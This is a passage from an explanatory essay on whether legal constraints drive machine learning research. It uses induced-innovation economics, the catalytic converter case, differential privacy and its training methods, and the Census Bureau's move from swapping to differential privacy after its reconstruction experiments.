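# How Privacy and Safety Constraints Have Driven Machine Learning Research

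## How a rule can direct research

Machine learning programs find patterns in data instead of following handwritten instructions. Much of that data describes people, and laws, contracts and research ethics restrict how developers may use it. Four techniques have developed alongside these restrictions: differential privacy (a mathematical limit on what any output reveals about one person), federated learning (training on data that stays with its holders), synthetic data (artificial records generated by a model) and machine unlearning (removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model). People who work on privacy often credit the restrictions with producing the techniques, and some advocates of AI safety rules expect laws on the most capable models to do the same for safety research. Both claims depend on whether research finds another way to build something when a rule forbids the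 easy way.

Economists have studied versions of the question of whether rules direct research since the 1930s, mostly for factories, power stations and cars. Their work suggests that rules sometimes do, and that the effect depends heavily on what other options a firm has.

### What the rules restrict

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which are set during training. The developer runs a training example through the model, measures the error between its output and the desired one, and computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as each parameter changes. The developer then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error, so that θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the error and η is the step size. Training repeats this cycle over the whole dataset, often many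 times, and the examples can leave traces in the final parameters.

The easy way to train a model is to copy every available record to one place and run the updates there. The law often restricts doing this with personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The best-known of these laws is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Here, "constraint" means any legal, contractual or ethical limit on what a developer may do with data or a model.

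Safety rules mostly concern the model itself, particularly frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Two fields of research are relevant to these rules. Alignment research tries to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Interpretability research studies what a model computes internally and why it gives its outputs. Developers cannot find the reason for an output by reading human-written code, because training sets the model's parameters automatically.

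### Prices, demand and the direction of invention

Economists use the term "induced innovation" for invention directed at a problem because a price or a rule has made solving it more valuable. The British economist John Hicks gave the classic statement of the idea in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). He argued that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it, so high wages encourage labour-saving machines.

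Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) presents a related formal theory, in which researchers seeking profit choose which kind of technology to improve. High prices attract them to technologies whose output is scarce, and large markets attract them to technologies that many producers will use. These incentives can conflict, but a constraint can create both at once, since it makes the old method more expensive and, if it applies to a whole industry, gives many firms a reason to buy the same solution. The total amount of research need not rise, because the engineers may have moved from other work.

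Any such theory depends on what researchers can learn from the market about what people want, and Lev-Aretz and Strandburg (2020), in *Privacy Regulation and Innovation Policy*, argue that markets for personal information distort this signal. Some of the harm from a data sale falls on people who took no part in it. Individuals often lack the information or time to act on their preferences. Prices also do not reflect social values such as the fair treatment of minorities. Aggregation makes all of these problems worse, because a company can combine scattered records to infer things that nobody meant to disclose.

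The argument also has a supply side. Lev-Aretz and Strandburg conclude that innovation which exploits large stores of personal data tends to earn too much, because newcomers cannot easily assemble the same data. Economists usually worry about the opposite problem, that inventors earn too little because rivals copy them. These excess earnings lead an unregulated market to favour collecting and exploiting personal data. A privacy rule that corrected this bias would redirect research, not stifle it as the rule's opponents expect.

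This argument is theoretical, and Lev-Aretz and Strandburg hold that a badly designed privacy rule could still dampen innovation. They also define "innovation" narrowly. They don't count feeding more personal data into a known method, even if the product improves, though they grant that extra data can spark new uses. By their definition, a rule that only shrinks a company's dataset reduces innovation less than the company is likely to report.

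### The Porter hypothesis

Michael Porter of Harvard Business School made a bolder claim in a short 1991 essay, that a strict environmental rule can push a firm to find improvements that may partly or more than fully repay the cost of complying. Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, set out the argument at length. They disputed the conventional view that a new rule can only add costs because firms have already found their cheapest way of working. Managers, they argued, have limited attention and poor information, and so leave profitable improvements undone. They pointed to a voluntary lighting programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Nearly 80 per cent of the upgrades that companies reported paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had made none of them before joining.

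Economists soon complained that the hypothesis was several hypotheses. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, separated them:

- The weak form holds only that regulation stimulates certain kinds of innovation. It does not promise that the innovation is worth its cost to the firm. If a firm was already maximising profit, an added constraint cannot leave it better off.
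- The narrow form holds that certain types of regulation stimulate innovation, namely those that fix an outcome and leave the process open.
- The strong form holds that the shock of a new rule leads firms to products or processes that satisfy the rule and raise profits too.

Jaffe and Palmer compared US manufacturing industries over time. When an industry's spending on pollution control rose, its research spending rose shortly afterwards, but its successful patent applications showed little relation to compliance costs. The extra research may have produced paperwork and minor adjustments. It may instead have produced environmental inventions in place of other ones, a shift the patent count could miss because it covered inventions of every kind. An earlier international study by Lanjouw and Mody, which Jaffe and Palmer describe, counted only environmental patents and found that they rose with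 compliance costs after a year or two. Both results would make sense if the rules redirected invention without increasing it, though the datasets differ too much to prove that.

The strong form has weaker support. Its evidence is mostly case studies. The broadest survey that Porter and van der Linde cite covered 181 waste-reduction measures at 29 American chemical plants, and only one measure raised net costs. But the survey included only measures the plants had adopted, so it left out any they had dropped because they looked unprofitable. The plants also cited the cost of waste disposal as a motive more often than regulation. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* reports that Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney responded with national totals, comparing $102 billion of American spending on pollution control in 1992 with estimated savings of less than $2 billion.

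The weak form is enough to explain the origin of new techniques, because a rule can cost an industry a great deal and still lead to something that nobody would otherwise have built. The stronger language nonetheless appears in debates on AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that well-designed rules often help innovation and credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. Abiri also notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment, so applying it to software is an argument by analogy.

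### Standards that no existing technique can meet

Whether a rule encourages research depends on how the regulator words it. A design standard prescribes a method, such as deleting the names and addresses from a dataset. A performance standard sets a result, such as that nobody can tell whether a given person is in the dataset, and leaves the method to the firm. A firm has little reason to look for a better method under a design standard, because it gains nothing by finding one, but a performance standard gives it a reason to find the cheapest method that works.

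Performance standards and design standards can be hard to tell apart in practice. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, cite Robert Leone's warning that regulators often derive a performance standard from one prototype, which can make that prototype effectively compulsory. Design standards also do not always stop research. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that US rules on sulphur dioxide, which in effect required power stations to install scrubbers, still led to better and cheaper scrubbers.

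Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, define a technology-forcing rule as a standard that firms cannot meet with existing technology. Neither of the previous two types has to demand that much. The classic example of technology forcing is the US Clean Air Act of 1970.

Earlier federal law had tied limits on car exhaust to what was already feasible, and progress was slow. In *International Harvester Company v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), in which the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled on the carmakers' request for more time, Judge Leventhal recalled the health secretary's 1967 complaint that the state of the art would "meander along" until regulation gave it a pull. He also recalled that the Justice Department had sued the four largest carmakers in 1969 for conspiring to delay emission controls. Congress then changed its approach and required new cars, from the 1975 model year,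 to emit at least 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons than the 1970 limits allowed. The statute left the choice of device to the makers, and it allowed a one-year suspension for those who had tried in good faith and could show that effective technology was not available. Lee Iacocca, then a vice president at Ford, warned that the law would halt American car production.

The catalytic converter, which predated the law, met the standard. It is a chamber in the exhaust pipe where a metal catalyst turns carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. According to Invention & Technology's *Doing The Impossible*, the French engineer Eugene Houdry began work on the problem in 1948, and by 1959 he had a "catalytic muffler" of 71 porcelain rods coated with alumina and platinum. Consumers were not asking for one, and the lead in petrol would have ruined the platinum.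 Houdry died in 1962, the year he received his patent. Carl Keith of Engelhard Industries worked on catalysts for forklift trucks, whose fumes were dangerous indoors, but that market was too small to repay his research. A car converter tested on leaded petrol lasted only 12,000 miles.

The prospect of a federal standard led companies to work on the problem at a larger scale. Engelhard put together a team of 33. Corning Glass Works, which had never worked on catalysis, assigned more than half of one laboratory to the problem and started building a factory before it had a product. Its engineer Rodney Bagley cut a single block of metal into a die that could extrude a ceramic honeycomb with hundreds of channels per square inch, and his colleagues Irwin Lachman and Ron Lewis found a way to make the ceramic withstand sudden heat. A parallel requirement to take the lead out of petrol removed the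 obstacle Houdry had faced.

In 1973 the EPA set softer interim limits for 1975, and Lee and colleagues report that Congress later postponed the full cuts until 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide. California's interim limits were still strict enough to require a catalyst on every new 1975 car sold there, Time magazine reported. Lee and colleagues also counted patents on emission controls from 1970 to 1998. Patenting rose with the estimated cost of compliance in the early 1970s and early 1990s, when the strictest new laws arrived, among both carmakers and parts suppliers. Between 1978 and 1981, after Congress had postponed the deadline, the relation between cost and patenting turned weakly negative. We cannot tell from the patents whether the companies took the effort away from other research.

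A regulator that sets standards existing technology cannot meet must also judge whether a firm is right when it says it cannot comply. The EPA was badly placed to do this. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how a 1969 legal settlement barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls. This left the EPA with little information, so it had to hold hearings and carry out its own technical assessments.

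### Invention, improvement and adoption

A rule can lead people to invent a technique, improve it, or use it, and the Clean Air Act influenced each of these to a different degree for the catalytic converter. The EPA's *Accomplishments and Successes of Reducing Air Pollution from Transportation* credits the agency's standards with having "directly sparked" the development and use of technologies such as the converter. That account is too simple, because Houdry had patented a converter before the standards existed.

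How much credit the rule deserves for each depends on what would probably have happened without it. The converter existed before the rule, and Houdry's stated motive was fear of lung cancer. It would probably have kept improving slowly, at the pace that forklift sales could pay for. But it is very hard to imagine it being fitted to nearly every new car, since buyers were not asking for it and the carmakers were accused of conspiring against it. So the rule deserves little credit for the first invention, a good deal for later ones, including the extruded honeycomb, and most of the credit for adoption.

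Dates help with this test but do not settle it. Engelhard revived its car project in February 1970, when President Nixon announced an early version of the standards, more than ten months before the Act became law. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005), a study of sulphur dioxide controls, likewise found that anticipating regulation stimulated invention, so a technique that predates a law may still owe something to it. The study also found that wide use helps improve a technology by giving engineers operating experience. A technique that arrives after a law may owe nothing to it if lower costs or better performance would have been reason enough to build it. Where the record allows, it helps to check what reasons the inventors gave at the time and whether firms not subject to the rule did the same thing.

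### What a firm can do instead of inventing

The carmakers asked for delay before they fitted converters, and most firms that face a constraint have several ways to respond. A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows how these options compare. Suppose a product is worth V = 100 to a firm, and the only known way of making it now breaks a rule. Research into a compliant technique costs R = 20 and succeeds with probability q = 0.6. If it fails, the firm drops the product. If the firm breaks the rule instead, it keeps the product but faces a fine of F = 100 if the regulator catches it, which happens with probability p. Paper compliance, which means satisfying the rule with documents or procedures and no technical change, may also be possible at a cost of 5.

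| Response | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Invent a compliant technique | qV − R = 60 − 20 | 40 |
| Break the rule, p = 0.5 | V − pF = 100 − 50 | 50 |
| Break the rule, p = 0.9 | V − pF = 100 − 90 | 10 |
| Paper compliance, where the rule accepts it | 100 − 5 | 95 |
| Withdraw the product | 0 | 0 |

A firm chooses research only when no cheaper response is available. With a fine of 100, the firm will prefer breaking the rule to doing research unless the chance of detection is above 0.6. If the chance of detection is 0.5, the fine has to exceed 120 to make research the better choice. If research has less than a 0.2 chance of success, it loses money on average and the firm gives up the product. This is one reason the state of the science matters. Houdry and Keith had raised q and lowered R for the converter years before Congress acted.

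This result depends partly on the assumption that a firm withdraws if its project fails. If the firm could break the rule instead, then at even odds of detection it would get 60 from trying research first and 50 from breaking the rule immediately, so it would try research. The invention can also come from a firm that the rule does not bind. If a supplier offers a compliant device for 30, the regulated firm nets 70 by buying it and has no reason to do research. The supplier can spread its costs over a whole industry, as Corning and Engelhard did. Tao's case study describes how Johnson Matthey, a precious metals company also new to the car industry, developed a converter because it expected the EPA's standards to create a market.

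Paper compliance is the hardest of these responses to prevent. At 95, it is better for a firm than every alternative in the table, and it would still be better than research even if the firm could fall back on it after the research failed. Heavier fines don't deter it, because a firm whose documents satisfy the rule has not broken the rule. Only changing what the rule accepts as proof makes a difference. For cars, the EPA could use an exhaust test, and it prescribed the test procedure in June 1971, on the same day as the limits. Rules on algorithms often require a process instead, and Abiri cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman's argument that companies can easily use such rules for their own ends.

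## Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on disclosure

Deleting names from records often fails to protect the people in them. In the mid-1990s the Massachusetts agency that buys health insurance for state employees gave researchers hospital records covering about 135,000 people, with the names removed but each patient's ZIP code, date of birth and sex left in. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, paid $20 for the Cambridge voter list, which included the same three details alongside each voter's name. Six people on the list shared a date of birth with the state's governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and only one lived in Weld's ZIP code, so Sweeney could identify the governor's medical records. She estimated that 87 per cent of Americans have a unique combination of ZIP code, date of birth and sex, though Philippe Golle later put the figure at 63 per cent.

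In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with each user's name replaced by a number. Reporters at the New York Times read the searches of user 4417749 and traced them to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. That October, Netflix released 100 million film ratings by about 480,000 subscribers and offered a prize for better recommendations. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov calculated that an attacker who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings and their dates could single out that subscriber's record 99 per cent of the time, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. In both cases the searches and ratings themselves identified people, so deleting another column would not have helped.

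### Why publishing only totals is not enough

Publishing totals instead of individual records can still expose people if the totals are exact. If a clinic reports 40 patients with HIV on Monday and 41 on Tuesday, anyone who knows who the only new patient was on Tuesday can infer that person's diagnosis. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that altering each total slightly does not protect people if an attacker can ask for enough totals.

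*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the proof with a simple model. A database covers n people, and each has one secret bit, such as 1 for a diagnosis and 0 for none. The attacker knows enough other facts to tell everyone apart, but may ask only for totals, such as how many people over 60 have the diagnosis. Each answer may be wrong by up to αn, where α is the maximum error as a share of the database.

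If the attacker asks about every possible group of people and then picks any list of secret bits that fits all the answers, that list is wrong about at most 4αn people. A list with more errors would make one kind of error, either 0 in place of 1 or 1 in place of 0, for more than 2αn people, and the answer about that group would have ruled it out. With errors of 5 per cent in the answers (α = 0.05), the attacker recovers at least 80 per cent of the secrets.

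This attack takes 2^n questions, which is impractical for a large database. Dinur and Nissim also found a practical version, in which the number of questions grows only in proportion to n and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, recovers the secrets. It works when the errors are well below √n. For a database of 10,000 people, √n is 100, so answers accurate to within a few people could reveal most of the database.

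Larger errors defeat the practical attack but do not guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a data holder who answers every question from a random half of the database. The answers are too inaccurate for the attack to work, but they can reveal everything about the people in that half. Blocking one known attack therefore does not ensure protection against others.

### The definition

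Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, proposed a definition of privacy that does not depend on any particular attack. It compares two databases that are identical except for one person's record. A procedure is private if it is almost equally likely to produce any given output from either database, so that someone who sees the output can learn little about that record. In its current form, the definition requires that

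Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- M is the procedure that turns a database into an output. It has to involve some randomness.
- D and D′ are any two databases that differ in one record.
- S is any set of possible outputs, and Pr is the probability that the output falls in it.
- ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change that probability. At ε = 0 the record makes no difference, and larger values allow more disclosure.
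- δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the ε limit fails. It has to be far below 1/n, because a procedure that publishes one random person's full record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

The original version had no δ, which Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, in *Our Data, Ourselves*, added later in 2006.

Suppose an attacker has narrowed someone's record down to two equally likely possibilities. If δ = 0 and ε = 0.5, seeing the output can raise the attacker's confidence in the right one from 50 per cent to at most 62 per cent. That limit rises to 88 per cent if ε = 2 and to over 99 per cent if ε = 5.

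The definition limits only what a person's own record adds to what others can learn. Dwork and colleagues use the example of a database that shows a link between smoking and heart disease. Anyone who knows that a man smokes can now make a better guess about his health. They could make the same guess if he had never been in the database, so the definition does not treat it as a privacy breach.

### From one count to ten

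Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have diabetes, using differential privacy with ε = 0.5. Changing one person's record changes this count by at most 1, a maximum that Dwork and colleagues call the sensitivity. They proved that the hospital can satisfy differential privacy by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero) whose scale is the sensitivity divided by ε. Here the scale is 1/0.5 = 2, so the noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or about 2.8.

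If the true count is 120, the hospital publishes 118 when the noise is −2, where the curve's height is 0.092. If one record were different and the true count were 119, publishing 118 would require noise of −1, where the height is 0.152. The ratio of the two heights is 1.65, or e^0.5, which is the most the definition allows, and no other published figure gives a larger ratio.

The noise exceeds 6 in either direction only about one time in twenty. An error of 6 hardly matters in a count of 120,000, but it makes a count of 5 useless.

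Repeated questions weaken the protection. If the hospital answered the same question ten times with fresh noise, an analyst could average the answers and cut the standard deviation from 2.8 to 0.9. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the ε values, which is why ε is also called the privacy budget. Ten counts at ε = 0.5 have a total ε of 5, which raises the permitted ratio from 1.65 to e^5, or about 148. To keep the total at 0.5, the hospital would have to use ε = 0.05 for each count, which would raise the standard deviation of the noise to about 28.

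Some sets of counts need less noise than others. If the hospital sorts its patients into age bands, changing one record can at most move a patient from one band to another, which changes two counts by one each. The sensitivity of the whole table is therefore 2, no matter how many bands it has.

Sweeney's remedy for re-identification, k-anonymity, requires the data holder to coarsen details such as dates of birth until every row in the published table matches at least k − 1 others on those details. The table can still reveal a diagnosis if everyone in a matching group shares it, and an attacker with a second table may be able to narrow the group down. Differential privacy instead constrains the procedure that produces the published results, and its guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, including the contents of a voter list.

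Encryption keeps data from people who lack the key, but it does not limit what the results of an analysis reveal to the people who read them. Differential privacy does, but in the usual arrangement a trusted server still holds the true records. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in a presentation that the method does not necessarily protect those records if someone hacks the server. People can instead add noise to their own data before handing it over, as some phone software does, but the totals then contain much more noise.

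### Training a model with differential privacy

Training a model can take thousands of updates, and each one draws on personal records. A developer could add noise to the finished parameters, but nobody has a good way to calculate how much one record can have changed them, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, limit the influence of each example during training instead. Their method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), repeats these steps:

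1. Pick a random group of examples, giving each one the same small chance of selection.
2. Compute the gradient for each example separately. Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C. If C is 4, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to 4 and keeps its direction, and a gradient of length 3 stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σC to each parameter's total, and divide by the size of the group.
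5. Update the parameters as in ordinary training, but with this noisy average in place of the true gradient.
6. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

With σ = 4, the noise on each parameter is four times the largest contribution any one example can make. But if several hundred examples push a parameter the same way, their combined contribution can be much larger than the noise. The model therefore learns patterns that many examples share and mostly misses details that appear in only one.

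Other researchers had already added noise during training. The main advance by Abadi and colleagues was a better way to account for the total privacy loss. The privacy loss of a training step is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of its result with a given record and the probability without it. This loss varies with the noise and is usually far below its worst case. The best earlier theorem used only an ε and a δ for each step, and its bound on the total was pessimistic. Abadi and colleagues instead tracked the moments of the loss, which are numbers that describe its distribution. Bounds on these moments can be added across steps, and the developer converts the total into a single ε at the end.

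In one example, training took 10,000 steps, each on about 1 per cent of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. The earlier theorem gave ε = 9.34, which allows a ratio of more than 11,000. For the same training and noise, the new method gave ε = 1.26, which allows a ratio of 3.5, because the proof had improved.

### What privacy costs

In 2016 the accuracy lost to privacy depended heavily on the task. On a standard test of reading handwritten digits, Abadi and colleagues' model scored 98.3 per cent without privacy, 97 per cent at ε = 8, 95 per cent at ε = 2 and 90 per cent at ε = 0.5. On small colour photographs it scored 73 per cent at ε = 8 and 67 per cent at ε = 2, compared with about 80 per cent without privacy. Even these results depended on a second set of photographs, which the team treated as public and used without privacy protection.

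The cost is still high for language models. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe a Google model with 1 billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start at ε ≤ 2. They compared its scores (in per cent) with those of two models trained without privacy:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
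| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that models trained privately today are about as useful as models trained without privacy protections roughly five years earlier. Private training may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, which also had a newer architecture and training recipe.

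Private training also uses a lot of computing power. The noise in each update has a fixed size, so it matters less when the update averages over more examples. VaultGemma used about 518,000 sequences of text in each update, and Google ran 100,000 updates on 2,048 chips. Each sequence was 1,024 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four times the size of the dataset.

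The team decided how to use this computing power with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small training runs to predict the results of large ones. Ordinary scaling laws relate a model's error to its size and the amount of training, and the private version adds the ratio of noise to batch size. For each combination of model size and noise, the team tried seven learning rates (step sizes) and fitted a curve to find the best one. They then trained for five lengths of time and fitted the error to the formula E + A/T^α, where T is the number of updates and the other three values come from the fit. The predicted error for the final model was within 1 per cent of the actual error.

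In return, VaultGemma showed no detectable memorisation, exact or approximate. The team gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some passages, at least approximately.

The formal guarantee is narrower than this result suggests because it covers a single sequence, not a person. If ten sequences mention the same person, their combined limit is ε = 20, which allows a ratio of nearly 500 million. The training data could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee covers each copy separately.

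More recent work has found that differential privacy can make a language model's writing less accurate in ways the usual measurements miss. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained an existing model further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that its original training data did not cover. They then had it write articles on those topics and measured the share of its claims that the real articles supported. The share was 37.7 per cent without privacy, 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9 per cent before this training, so at ε = 8 it had apparently learned nothing useful about the topics. The drop at ε = 16 was too small to rule out chance, but human reviewers also found fewer supported claims in the private model's articles.

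Ramesh and colleagues found that the private models made up false statements, whereas the definition leads us to expect them to leave out facts that appear only once or twice. They trace the false statements to the noise, which spreads the model's predictions over more possible next words, including wrong ones. The problem did not show up in perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and the private models often scored better on it. VaultGemma also made more factual errors than the ordinary Gemma models.

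No authority has settled how much accuracy an organisation should give up for privacy. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's advice for organisations that need to check a vendor's claims, and it arranges the questions to ask in a pyramid. According to Nextgov's *NIST issues guidance on a mathematical approach to data privacy* (2023), an organisation can achieve a strong ε only if it meets the conditions in the lower layers. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the guidelines, said in NIST's announcement that there is "no simple answer" to balancing privacy with usefulness. He added that small groups may need more noise because they stand out. Noise also distorts small groups' figures more, so strong protection can make a minority's statistics the least reliable.

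### How much the law contributed

Differential privacy came from theoretical computer science. The 2006 paper by Dwork and colleagues cites fifteen works on databases, statistics and cryptography, including Goldwasser and Micali's 1984 work on encryption, and no laws. Dwork and colleagues started from semantic security, the cryptographic principle that an encrypted message should not help an attacker learn anything about its contents. They had to relax it because a statistic that reveals nothing about the data is useless. Cohen and colleagues write that the discovery of reconstruction attacks "directly led to" the definition of differential privacy. The 2006 paper appeared in March, months before the AOL and Netflix releases, so those releases cannot have prompted it.

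The law may have had an indirect influence. Many statistical agencies must by law keep people's answers confidential, and the paper builds on decades of research into how to publish statistics safely. But the agencies were meeting that duty with older methods, and the law did not require anything like the new definition.

The law's influence on DP-SGD is harder to judge. Most of the method's inventors worked at Google, which had reason to prepare for stricter rules when they published in 2016, the year the EU adopted the GDPR. But they gave technical and ethical reasons for the work, noting that training data often contains sensitive information and that other researchers had recovered images of faces from a facial recognition model.

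Neither the GDPR nor HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, mentions differential privacy. The HIPAA rules let a hospital treat data as anonymous if it removes 18 listed kinds of identifier and does not know of a way to identify anyone from the rest. A hospital that can comply by deleting columns has little reason to add noise. The GDPR's test depends more on the result than on the steps taken, exempting data only if nobody can identify the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use.

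In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that named differential privacy and directed NIST to write guidance on evaluating it. Near and colleagues wrote their guidelines in response. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, two months before NIST published the final version. The technique was nearly twenty years old by then, so the order could have helped people use it but could not have prompted its invention.

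The law has had a clearer influence on adoption. Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024) point out in *You Still See Me* that most legal duties end once data no longer counts as personal, so a company can avoid those duties by adding enough noise to its data. They also report that in 2022 the head of Meta's private computation team cited increased regulation as a reason for the company's interest in such techniques, which Meta wanted to use to measure whether people who saw an advertisement bought the product. The law had little to do with the invention of differential privacy and may have helped to improve it, but it gave companies a strong reason to use it.

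### Collecting data that nobody collected before

Yew and colleagues think this incentive can do harm because organizations can use a technique for limiting disclosure to justify collecting more data. They quote Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth's observation that Apple and Google used differential privacy to gather data they "had previously not been gathering at all". They make the same complaint about private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their shared customers without exchanging full lists. An advertiser could use it to connect what people view online with what they buy in shops.

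A smaller ε does not answer this objection, because an insurer could still learn from a perfectly private dataset that smokers cost more to treat, and then charge more to a smoker whose record was never in it. Yew and colleagues therefore propose that companies owe a duty to everyone their systems affect, including people not in the data. They also want limits on how companies may use data that no longer counts as personal.

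Defenders of the technique can reply that learning about populations is the purpose of statistics, and that a rule against it would stop medical research as well as targeted advertising. Yew and colleagues accept that these techniques can protect people, and their criticism mostly excludes cases where a company uses them to support something its system already does. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a company would have done without the technique. Adding noise protects people if the company would have collected the raw data anyway, but if it would have collected nothing, people disclose a little more than before and the company gains a new source of information about them. Kearns and Roth's account suggests that Apple and Google would not have collected the data otherwise.

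## The US census, a confidentiality law and a banned method

A confidentiality statute led the US Census Bureau to protect its 2020 results with differential privacy. This is the clearest case of a law driving adoption of the technique. The bureau would collect its data with or without differential privacy, because the Constitution requires a count of the population every ten years. In June 2026, the bureau's parent department banned the method, although the statute stayed in force.

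### A duty to hide and a duty to publish

Congress enacted the confidentiality law, Title 13 of the US Code, in 1954. Section 9 forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything from which a reader could identify the data that a particular person or business supplied, and breaking it is a crime. Section 9 is a performance standard because it sets a result and leaves the method to the bureau, but it is vague because it does not define how certain an identification has to be. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that at an event, George Cook, the bureau's acting director, interpreted section 9 as covering identification through database reconstruction, and bureau leaders called the acceptable level of risk a policy decision.

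The bureau also has to publish useful statistics. States use its counts for census blocks, the smallest areas it reports on, to draw voting districts, and they want each block's residents broken down by race and voting age. More detailed tables make it easier to identify the people counted in them.

### From withheld figures to noise

The bureau relied on coarsening and suppression for its older tables. Coarsening means publishing less detail, such as age bands instead of ages. Suppression means leaving a figure out. If a county has 60 brewery workers and the table's figures for all but one of its towns add up to 57, anyone can subtract to find the missing 3, so the bureau has to withhold a second figure to protect the first. These methods removed a lot of detail. The 1980 redistricting file, the last without noise, had no voting-age counts and covered blocks only in some areas.

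From 1990 the bureau protected the census with swapping, which exchanged the locations of similar households in different areas before the bureau made the tables. A reader who found an unusual family in a block could therefore not be sure it lived there. In 2002 the bureau began adding noise to the inputs of the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which cover jobs and pay, by multiplying each employer's figures by a random factor before totalling them. In 2008 it used differential privacy in a map of commuting called OnTheMap, two years after Dwork, McSherry and colleagues published the definition.

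In *An American privacy emergency*, a post that six other researchers co-signed, Dwork (2026) says noise methods arose because demand for detail kept growing while the law forbade publishing identifiable data. If so, the law contributed more to the older noise methods than to differential privacy, whose inventors started from cryptography. But section 9 required confidentiality throughout these decades, so it alone cannot explain why the methods changed when they did.

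### The bureau attacks its own tables

After the 2010 census, the bureau's researchers tested whether swapping had worked. They treated the published counts as equations and solved for individual records that fitted them, each giving a person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. When they compared these records with the confidential originals, about 46 per cent matched on all five details, and 71 per cent matched when ages were allowed to differ by a year.

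The reconstructed records had no names, so the team searched commercial databases for people of the same age and sex in the same block. This matched names to about 138 million records. The confidential data confirmed 38 per cent of those matches, which covered about 52 million people, or 17 per cent of the population.

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022) that the experiment had no control group. A crowded block contains people of most ages, so a made-up resident will often match a real one. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated this kind of guessing and concluded that chance would produce most of the matches. An outside attacker, with no confidential file to check against, could not tell which 38 per cent of the names were correct.

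John Abowd, the bureau's former chief scientist, replied with colleagues in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023). Using age bands instead of exact ages, they found that in 70 per cent of blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fitted the published tables. An attacker could therefore know that those records were right without seeing the originals. For 3.4 million people in these blocks, guessing the most common race and ethnicity around them would have been wrong, but the team inferred theirs with 95 per cent accuracy.

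This answers the objection about chance for those blocks. It does not settle whether learning a neighbour's race or age does much harm, but section 9 makes no exception for harmless facts. Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the bureau tried several replacements for swapping and chose differential privacy because it kept the statistics most useful among those that stopped the attack. The law was thus the main reason for the adoption, but the bureau had used weaker methods under the same law until its staff measured how weak they were.

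### The dispute over the 2020 figures

For the 2020 census, the bureau added noise to counts at each level from the nation down to the block. The state populations that determine seats in Congress stayed exact. The bureau then adjusted the noisy counts so that none was negative and smaller areas added up to larger ones. This adjustment biases the counts. Noise on a true count of zero is as likely to be negative as positive, and turning the negative results into zeros leaves only the errors that add people. Because the totals are fixed, the adjustment has to subtract the added people from other counts, usually those of larger groups.

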